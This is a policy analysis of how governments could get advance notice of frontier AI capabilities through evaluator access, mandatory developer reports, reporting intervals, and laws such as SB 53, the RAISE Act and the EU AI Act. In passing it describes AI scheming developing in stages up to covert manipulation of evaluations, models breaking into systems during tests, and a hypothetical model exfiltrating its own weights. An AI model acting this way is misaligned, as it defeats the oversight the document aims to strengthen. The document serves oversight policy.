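METR saw far better evidence than its readers did. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that removing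 them made METR's work harder to check. As with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, neither reason has to stop a company from giving a government a confidential copy.

The study also let METR compare the public risk report that Anthropic issued in August with a private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration under way at the time. An outsider with only the public report could not have made that comparison.

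### Estimating compute from outside

Outside estimates of how much compute individual developers use have improved. In May 2026 a writer at Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues notable models, admitted to having no "great estimate" of the compute used by each of the five best-resourced developers. By September the group had published estimates for five leading companies in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had helped by disclosing the total power capacity of its data centres, which let Epoch work out roughly how many chips they held.

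A company's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its next model. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies rarely disclose this breakdown, but Epoch could study the two Chinese firms because they had disclosed their spending while preparing to list on a stock exchange. To get notice of a large training run, governments would need the same kind of breakdown from the leading developers before the run.

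Outsiders do much better when they compare models that anyone can use. They can check AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had put it at 4 months across capabilities in general. A government without an institute like AISI could therefore estimate how much time defenders have.

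### The RUSI proposals for secure access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce that RUSI set up with support from Google. The taskforce held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Hurel and colleagues found that decisions about access were still ad hoc. Developers restrict access because they fear theft, so evaluators often lack the information they need.

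The taskforce adopted three levels of access from earlier work by Jacob Charnock and colleagues:

| Level | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | The model's answers to prompts, and basic documentation |
| AL2, "grey box" | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output token, the ability to fine-tune the model, and more detail about its training |
| AL3, "white box" | The model's weights (its trained parameters), training data and full development records |

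METR had AL2 access in one respect when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI supplied the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. An evaluator with only AL1 access can show that a model fails but may misidentify the cause.

Hurel and colleagues rated each kind of access for risks such as model theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. Ordinary prompting and access to evaluation results had the lowest overall risk, although an attacker could use evaluation results to find weak points in a model's safeguards. Evaluation results are therefore among the safer things for a company to share, which is encouraging for governments that want reports from developers.

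Proposed safeguards include credentials that expire automatically, secure environments from which evaluators cannot export data, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Legal protection for good-faith research would reassure evaluators. Under the same proposals, developers and evaluators would agree on common terms and security standards, then revise the risk ratings as real incidents occur. Revision is important because the ratings rest on expert judgement and some of the threats are hypothetical.

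If developers adopted these measures, they would lose one of their better reasons for refusing access. They would still decide who gets access, because the taskforce did not try to define "sufficient access" or give any evaluator a right to it. One proposed contract term would require evaluators who discovered a capability with both civilian and harmful uses to tell the developer within a set number of hours. The list of controls contains no matching duty to tell a government, so officials would need to negotiate one.

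### Researchers' incentives

Academics advance their careers by publishing, and this affects which warnings governments get. A new way to attack a model can make a good paper, but repeating last year's test on this year's model usually won't, even though monitoring consists of such repetition. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that current evaluations seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the interests of the public or regulators.

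Publishing a test can also spoil it if the questions end up in a model's training data, so the institute suggested that governments keep some evaluations confidential. An academic who agreed to keep a test confidential would get less credit for the work.

Dangerous findings are even harder to handle, because a researcher who discovers that a model can help with a weapon cannot safely publish the details. In cyber security, researchers usually tell the company instead. Proposals for confidential sharing with government have mostly focused on developers. Under Mulani and Whittlestone's pilot, for example, officials would have received confidential reports from developers but only consulted academics on their recommendations. A secure contact point for researchers would cost little, and they could use it without a developer's permission unless a nondisclosure agreement prevented them.

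Independent researchers also have ties to the companies they study. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that developers give it access and computing credits. A footnote in the original time-horizon paper lists one author as working at Anthropic and says that author did the work at METR. Government funding also has an influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Evaluation of foundation models* discloses that a UK government programme supported *Under the radar?* and that the public funding body UKRI supplied the initial hypotheses.

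None of these ties proves that a finding is biased. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's risk report while relying on Anthropic for access. The institute found that evaluators without existing relationships with companies had limited access, so the ties are more likely to limit who can do this work than to bias findings.

### What more research funding could fix

Public funding could solve several of these problems without help from developers. It could pay for longer tasks and the skilled people who set and mark them, and let evaluators test every important release rather than only some. It could also support research on harms that appear only when people use a system. In a report on AI in the public sector, covered by Think Digital Partners (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute identified difficulties in measuring social effects and later harms. The evidence of these effects and harms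 is in hospitals, schools and benefit offices, and governments already control access to many of these places.

*Under the radar?* ranked exploratory work to help governments decide which risks deserve attention as the most workable use of evaluations at the time, ahead of investigating a particular company and licensing models before sale. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute cautioned policymakers, in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, against basing decisions on evaluations alone. Horizon scanning can use less reliable tests than licensing can, so imperfect independent research can still be worth funding.

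Evaluators need both money and access to test unreleased models. More funding would help them make good use of any access they get, but it would not oblige developers to provide it.

Governments depend entirely on developers for other facts, including plans for training runs, the share of compute that goes to each model, the use of unreleased models in a company's own research, and near misses known only inside the company. Developers could volunteer all of this information, and Anthropic has volunteered some of it to METR. But the researchers who examined Anthropic's data this autumn did so at the company's invitation, and Anthropic decided what they could disclose.

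## The case for mandatory progress updates

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023), published four months after the white paper, recommended that the government stop relying on voluntary disclosure and make reporting mandatory for foundation model developers that operate in the UK or sell to UK organisations. Developers would have to tell the government when they began a large training run. They would also have to report on their training data, the results of their internal audits and their supply chains, including the companies that provide data, computing power and hosting.

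The institute's main reason was that government officials got most of their insight into AI research, development and use from industry experts. It feared that the resulting rules would suit the largest companies best. It also pointed out that most regulators see a technology only when somebody sells or uses it. An error in a foundation model can affect every product built on it, but the regulator of one such product may struggle to reach the company that trained the model.

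Alongside the reports, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted analysts inside government who could make their own assessments. It suggested that they track the use of computing power through company accounts, import duties and export controls, as well as figures that developers volunteered. Officials could then check the reports against these records. If a company reported one large training run after importing enough chips for three, for example, officials could ask it to explain the difference.

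The institute wanted the Foundation Model Taskforce, the government team that later became AISI, to test the requirements with industry on voluntary or contractual terms first, and Parliament to make them compulsory later. Officials could build on the developers' recent promise of early access. The government can enforce a contract, but only against companies that have agreed to sign it.

Only the voluntary stage was introduced. In July 2026 the institute called for a regulator. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed model access and incident reporting in its report *Guardrails for growth*. Neither would give officials advance notice of a training run.

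### What a duty would change

A company that reports voluntarily decides what to leave out and when to report. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published the model's system card, the document that describes its tests and risks, 86 days later, on 8 August. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had never committed to a date. The problem is worse for work that never becomes a product. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that much of the best information on the automation of AI research "remains inside company walls".

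A duty to report at fixed intervals would make a company's silence easier to interpret. When reporting is voluntary, an official who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company has nothing to report or prefers not to say. If reports were required every quarter, the official would have a reason to contact the company when one was missing.

The company would still write the answers, so the law has to specify precisely what information they must include. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for "information, reports, or records" from developers of powerful models. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the order did not specify what those reports had to contain.

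Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, also explain why an honest company might want a law. A company that reports a fault risks leaking commercial secrets, damaging its reputation and attracting lawsuits. If two companies find the same fault and only one reports it, customers hear only about the problem in that company's product. Developers may therefore hold back reports until they know their rivals will report too.

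Voluntary schemes can reduce this difficulty. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute safety information should receive it from others, and that companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. But a company with a lot to hide might reasonably give up both the information and the deposit. A legal duty would also cover that company if the law could reach it, though a competitor abroad or below the legal threshold could still stay silent.

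The strength of this argument depends on who reads the reports. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety. This can only happen if customers and investors see the results. A company that discloses problems in a confidential update avoids most of the embarrassment, so it needs less protection from rivals that stay silent. But confidentiality also leaves a careful company with little to advertise. The argument from competition therefore supports mandatory publication more strongly than mandatory reporting to government.

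Reports in a common format should let officials compare developers. In 2024 each company set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Pistillo and Stix found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had some provision for alerting government or other outside bodies when a model reached a threshold, while OpenAI had none.

Even identical forms would not make the figures comparable, because a score depends on how the company ran the test. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20% of single attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One company could honestly report 20% and another 89% for equally capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a blueprint for federal rules, which it says does not state the prerequisites for comparable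 transparency reports and outside audits. Somebody has to write common tests before companies' figures can be compared. A voluntary scheme could use the same tests, but its totals would omit any company that declined to join.

A legal duty should also survive a change of management. One complaint in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal law, is that developers can revise their own safety commitments at will. This argument supports legislation rather than an executive order, which a president can revoke as quickly as a company can drop a promise. Under Biden's order, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter, but Donald Trump repealed the order, as he had promised, when he returned to office in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. Statutes are harder to undo, although ARI's own plan would lapse after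 nine years unless Congress renewed it.

The greatest benefit for horizon scanning would be notice before release. Mulani and Whittlestone's pilot would have provided this notice by agreement, but AISI's voluntary access has begun with finished models. A duty to report could make early notice routine if legislators set an early deadline. Pistillo and Stix thought the compulsory schemes of 2024, like the voluntary ones, called for information too late to be of much use.

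*The Closing Window*, which is about preserving the option to prevent dangerous models, helps to explain why notice before training is particularly valuable. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Training also leaves many copies of the model on different machines, and no one can reliably prove that a company has deleted them all. A government that wants to be able to prevent a dangerous model, and not just manage it, therefore has to learn of the plan before training begins. A duty to notify would not by itself give officials the power to stop the training.

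Finally, the law can punish false reports. Kolt and colleagues think penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting would push companies to set up proper systems for collecting the facts. Some developers accept part of this. A transparency proposal from Anthropic would require a company to name an officer responsible for its safety framework and to confirm, before deploying a frontier model, that it had implemented the framework. The officer would check that statement more carefully if a false one were illegal.

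Penalties deter a company only if it expects to be caught. With a one in ten chance of detection, a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $1 million. ARI's plan covers only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training, and $1 million would deter few of them. ARI would therefore have government examiners inspect developers' safety practices, and would protect employees who disclosed violations. Legislators would also need to distinguish lies from mistakes. If companies could be fined for honest forecasts that proved wrong, they would stop forecasting, and officials would lose some of the information they most wanted.

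### What an update would contain

Kolt and colleagues list in detail the information companies would report, divided by who should see it. Only governments would receive a company's plans for current and upcoming training runs, including the model's design, compute, data and training objectives. They would also learn how people use the company's existing models and what new uses the company expects. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. The list also includes cases where a company's own safety procedures failed or its staff did not adopt them, information that few companies would choose to publish.

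The appendices give very specific examples. For cyber security, a developer would list its cloud providers, its training hardware and the data centres where it trains its models. For biology, it would list the research papers, laboratory protocols and other biological data in the training set. These details would let officials ask about a worrying ability before there was a finished model to test.

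Kolt and colleagues left open whether the law should require reports a fixed number of days before or after deployment, or tie them to a level of capability or risk, which is harder to define.

Pistillo and Stix, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, prefer to tie reports to capability. They want developers to report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model needs before it can have a dangerous one, as soon as internal tests first detect them. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers draw tree diagrams of the events that must happen before an accident. Pistillo and Stix compare the model to a burglar, who cannot empty a vault without knowing how to pick locks and cannot pick locks without good hand-eye coordination.

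Scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend, could develop in steps. A model must first be able to reason about itself and the people who oversee it. It could later work out that these people are more likely to stop it if they discover its goals. It might then learn to pursue those goals covertly, first under weak oversight and then under strong oversight. Finally, it might become able to manipulate its own evaluations without anyone noticing. Officials who received a report at each step would have several warnings before the final step.

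The scheme would probably work best in the middle of the scale. Early steps such as "can achieve goals" describe so many models that officials would learn very little from reports of them. At the other end, a report based on evaluations will miss a model that can deceive its evaluators unnoticed. Pistillo and Stix present their list as an illustration and say that researchers will need to work out the links in more detail. The steps for cyberattack are easier to test, because evaluators can see whether a model breaks into the practice network.

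*The Closing Window* recommends that governments protect employees who come forward and require developers to report their capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Hardware figures would help officials judge whether a company could start a large training run without buying anything new. They could also be useful in diplomacy. The paper suggests that rival states exchange facts about where large data centres are and how models inside companies are progressing, which a government can do only if it has those facts.

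ARI's blueprint, from August 2026, comes closest to a regular progress update. It focuses on how far AI is automating a developer's own research, which ARI regards as the capability most likely to make progress outpace the government's reviews of its standards. Each covered developer would file a confidential quarterly report, with figures that an auditor could check and an account of how people oversee the automated work, and would report any material change within four business days. The government would publish only an annual summary of the companies' combined figures, and could send accredited examiners to a company if it had cause. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI was pressing the same subject in October.

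Which figures companies report would matter a great deal. The share of a company's code that AI writes, for instance, could approach 100% while people still chose every experiment. The number of experiments that AI systems designed and ran without human approval would be a better measure of how much control people had kept. Officials would probably need both figures, and would need each company to count them the same way for several quarters before a trend meant much.

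The proposals also differ over which developers should report. To limit the burden to a handful of rich companies, ARI would apply its duties to a company that had started or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted reports on all powerful foundation models available in the UK, partly because "frontier" is hard to define and its meaning keeps changing. ARI's narrower rule suits a government watching for the first appearance of a dangerous ability, while the institute's broader rule would show more of what people are using but produce many more reports.

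A compute threshold also goes out of date. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and would not have to report it. The range is so wide that nobody could set the right threshold in advance. ARI proposes regular reviews and, eventually, a definition based on what models can do.

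### A worked example

Suppose a developer notifies the government on 1 January that it is about to train a large model, and starts training on 1 February. Its own engineers start using the model on 15 June, and the company releases it to the public on 1 October. The table compares four signals that officials might receive. A negative number means the signal arrives after internal use has begun.

| Signal | Date | Days before release | Days before internal use | What officials still do not know |
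|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of training | 1 January | 273 | 165 | What the model will be able to do, and whether the training will succeed |
| Quarterly summary | 30 June | 93 | −15 | Faults that the developer has missed or left out, and anything that happens in July |
| Access to the model | 1 September | 30 | −78 | How the developer trained the model and how its staff have used it |
| Publication | 1 October | 0 | −108 | Whatever the developer has not published |

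The training notice gives officials 273 days' warning, which they could use to hire testers, build harder tests and find out which public services might be exposed. But on 1 January they would know only the size of the training run, its timetable and what the developer hoped to achieve. The run might fail, or the developer might decide not to release the model. If officials announced an emergency after every notice, ministers would soon start ignoring the warnings.

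By the end of June the developer has a working model and test results, so the quarterly summary can describe the model's actual abilities. That still leaves 93 days before release, enough time for a security agency to warn the operators of power stations and hospitals. A summary on 31 March would have come 184 days before release, in the middle of training, when the developer might have had some preliminary results.

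Once officials have access to the model on 1 September, they no longer have to rely on the developer's claims about what it can do. AISI's work on Mythos Preview suggests that 30 days is long enough for useful testing, but that is a short time to fix the weaknesses the tests expose. Officials who had received the earlier reports could choose their tests in advance and spend the whole month on the abilities that looked most worrying.

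Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so the danger could realistically begin when people inside the company start to use the model, on 15 June. The notice of training comes 165 days before that date, but the quarterly summary comes 15 days after it and access comes 78 days after. A deadline of four business days, like ARI's, would bring news of internal use forward to about 21 June, if the law counted internal use as a material change. The government would hear of internal use in advance only if the law required a report before it began.

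No single report in this example could replace the others. Officials would need a series of increasingly complete reports, as in Mulani and Whittlestone's pilot. They would also need to hear about cancellations, because otherwise the government's list of planned models would accumulate models that nobody was going to build.

### How often developers should report

The right interval between updates depends on how fast the technology is changing. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a developer that reported a ten-hour horizon on 1 January would have models with a horizon of about 12 hours by its next report if it reported monthly, 17 hours if quarterly, 28 hours if every six months and 80 hours if annually.

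Officials often need the figure between reports, when the latest one is already out of date. Halfway between reports, the true value would be about 1.3 times the last reported value if reports were quarterly, and 2.8 times if they were annual. A minister who used an annual report in July could be planning for models much weaker than those already in use. In the worked example, an annual report due on 31 December would have described the new model 91 days after its public release.

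Monthly reports would be more current than quarterly ones, but each increase in frequency adds less benefit and more work. Developers would have to prepare twelve reports a year instead of four, and government staff would have to read them. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a single model, so there might often be too little time to measure anything properly before a monthly report was due.

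Slower progress would weaken the case for quarterly reports. If capability doubled every eight months, it would grow by a factor of only about 1.3 in a quarter, though an annual report would still miss a large change. AISI's sharp revision of its cyber estimate last winter is a reason not to assume that progress will stay slow when setting the interval.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas a developer's best model improves in jumps. A company could finish a much better model on 1 July, the day after a quarterly report, and owe nothing more until 30 September. The schedule therefore needs an additional rule for important events. Developers would still report the trend quarterly, but they would also report a new model within a few days if it departed from that trend.

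The rule for important events would need a definition that companies could not easily argue their way around. Senate bill S. 4656, before the U.S. Congress, offers one possible wording, "materially concerning model behavior", and lists examples, including greater ability in cyberattack, evasion of safeguards, deception, abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and automated research towards more powerful AI. The word "materially" is open to dispute, but examples give a company's lawyers less freedom than a general phrase would.

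### Proposals in Congress

American legislators produced several competing plans in 2026. On 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary access, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of nearly 270 pages. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would require large frontier developers to tell the government about critical safety incidents. It would also establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

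The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) groups transparency rules, outside verification and whistleblower protections in one subtitle. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the transparency rules as similar to state laws in California and New York, and calls the audits the best part. Licensed auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed them. However, Transformer found nothing in the text that would force a company to act on the auditors' recommendations.

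In exchange for these duties, the draft would block state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. This makes the bill hard to judge as a source of early warning. A single federal report would spare developers from sending slightly different documents to many states, but a weak federal duty could displace stronger state ones. ARI's blueprint avoids this problem by treating the federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

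In July, Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill concerned mainly with emergencies. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that AI companies would have to notify the government of incidents and failures and adopt a formal response procedure, which could range from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Lieu thought it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had needed an export law to hold back Anthropic's models. His bill would tie reporting to a response, which most reporting proposals leave for later, but both would still depend on something having gone wrong.

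A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs is meant to inform the public. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would decide what developers must disclose about training data, compute, testing and safeguards. Beyer wants users to be able to judge whether to trust a model. Officials would get some of the same facts that Kolt and colleagues list, but companies would have good reason to leave out of a public disclosure anything that could help a competitor or a criminal.

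Support for compulsory disclosure crosses party lines. The conservative America First Policy Institute wants AI companies to disclose how they build and safeguard their systems, partly so that policymakers know the systems' national security capabilities. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress asks Congress to legislate for incident reporting and for transparency about the risks of automated AI research. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

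Those who agree that companies should disclose more have not yet agreed on a law. The June text was only a draft for comment, and Transformer doubted that it would get far. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, again at the expense of state laws. Ten days later, Gold (2026) described in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* a separate measure under which the FTC would enforce disclosure by certain companies. In late October, when ARI put forward its latest proposal, a task force under Jay Clayton was still shaping the government's relationship with the developers.

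## What reporting laws require and whom they reach

No US federal law generally requires an AI developer to report dangerous behaviour by its models. A CNA explainer of 16 September 2026 covers the rules that do apply. Public companies must disclose a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known weaknesses in its product. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody loses data or money.

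Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have tried to fill this gap with laws aimed at developers, and British ministers are trying to do so with a cyber security bill. The laws differ most in when they require reporting. A few provisions require developers to tell officials about a model before the public can use it, while most of the others require a report after something has gone wrong.

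### Executive Order 14110

The earliest and most ambitious of these duties came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large model that could seriously threaten national security, public health or safety. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the training process and the model's weights from theft. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

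Until officials wrote better definitions, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act because Congress had passed no AI statute he could use. The 1950 law lets presidents survey industries that matter to national defence. Anyone who wilfully ignores such a survey risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the Act restricts what officials may publish from the answers.

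In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, companies would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. If the developer in the earlier worked example, which started training on 1 February, had settled its plan by the end of September, it would have had to notify the bureau by 15 October, 109 days before training began and almost a year before release.

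Reporting would have required modest work. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had reported, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The quarterly reports never started, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had collected some information from leading developers. Critics doubted that a president could use a law about industrial capacity to demand continuing reports on commercial software, and no court settled the question.

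### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), anyone who has trained a model on that scale, or started to, is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

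The revenue test spares start-ups and universities, but it also limits civil fines to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state. A young company with rich investors and few sales could therefore train a very capable model and face no civil fine for failing to make these reports.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must review it every year. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without supervision, or that escape the control of their developer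 or user.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far it used outside evaluators. Companies can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. These documents help outsiders judge a company's methods, but companies publish them only when they release the model, so officials get no time to prepare for it.

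SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are the closest the law comes to requiring progress updates. The developer in the worked example began using its model on 15 June and released it on 1 October. California would have learned about the risks of that use from a summary at the end of June, three months before the public saw the model.

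This requirement is unusual, and few outsiders had any view of internal deployment before it. But the legislature left companies a good deal of freedom. A developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by writing to OES. It also sends only a summary of its own conclusions, without the compute figures, training plans or test scores that an analyst would need to question them.

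Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The statute lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

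Only the deception category can produce a report before anyone has been harmed, which makes it the most useful of the four for horizon scanning. It also gives a company's lawyers the most to argue about. They can dispute whether the model really deceived anyone, whether the test was designed to provoke deception, and whether the added risk was material. If a model stole its own weights and copied them to a rented server, and engineers deleted the copy an hour later, the company would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes.

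The statute shortens the deadline to 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's fuller explanation matches this, but its list of duties refers to incidents that involve death or serious injury. A company that waited for an injury would report too late to help prevent it. The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so OES may learn of the incident later.

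California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, unreported incidents or materially false statements about compliance. Members of the public cannot sue over these violations. Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting concerns. This may be the law's best protection against misleading summaries, because those employees know what a summary has left out.

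### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of this design. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act before they understand a risk may fix a poor policy in law, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first.

SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so California lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose what they do and why. Government bodies then check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well the practices work. The idea came from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the governor commissioned before the legislature passed SB 53. On this account, the law is closer to horizon scanning than to ordinary regulation,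 because its main product is information for the people who will write later laws.

California so far relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and OES has no general power to inspect a developer or test its models. False statements are illegal, but the attorney general has to discover that a statement is false before acting on it. Ziosi et al. accept much of this and say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that automates AI research.

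They also point out that early choices about implementation, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years. The people making those choices belong to a small community. Since working on the report, one of the writers has joined OES, which receives the companies' summaries, and another has joined Anthropic, which must send them. A member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. California probably could not have found many suitable experts without such connections, but the connections are another reason to want some checks that do not depend on people who move between government and the companies.

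### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is weaker than the bill legislators passed in June 2025. That bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds.

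Two remaining differences affect early warning. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office to oversee developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has long handled confidential company reports. The office will probably prove more valuable than the shorter deadline. Receiving a report twelve days sooner helps in an emergency, but staff who read every company's reports for several years can notice changes from one report to the next.

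Illinois has followed with SB 315, and Ziosi and colleagues count the state's framework among those that SB 53 inspired. Similar laws reduce the work for companies, which can prepare one set of documents and adapt it. But a gap in California's definitions may reappear wherever legislators have copied them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act now requires earlier notice than any of the other laws. It applies to "general-purpose AI models", the EU's term for foundation models, and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities that could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold.

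Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". A recital, one of the numbered explanations before the Act's articles, explains that developers can give notice early because training takes so much planning that they can know how much compute they will use before training ends. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission also asked developers to estimate the total before they start the main training run.

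Because of the words "will be met", a notice can be due before training begins. Suppose the developer in the worked example settled its plan on 1 January and began training on 1 February, using 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate over 100 days. It would know on 1 January that the model was going to cross the threshold, so its notice would be due by 15 January. If the duty began only when the model reached 10²⁵ operations, which would happen on 10 February, the notice would not be due until 24 February, after training had begun. Both dates are months before release.

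A developer could still dispute whether it owed notice that soon. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and a recital excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. An American company could argue that a model it had not yet decided to sell in Europe was outside the Act, even if its engineers were already using it every day in California. The company's decision to sell the model in Europe, rather than any technical decision, would then determine when European officials heard about it.

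Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and keep technical documents for the Commission's AI Office. The documents cover the model's design, training data, computing resources and training time, including details that OpenAI withheld from the public for GPT-4. The office receives them on request, so they are more useful for answering questions officials already have than for finding unexpected risks.

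The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is wider than California's because it includes damage far below $1 billion, but it still covers only incidents that cause harm.

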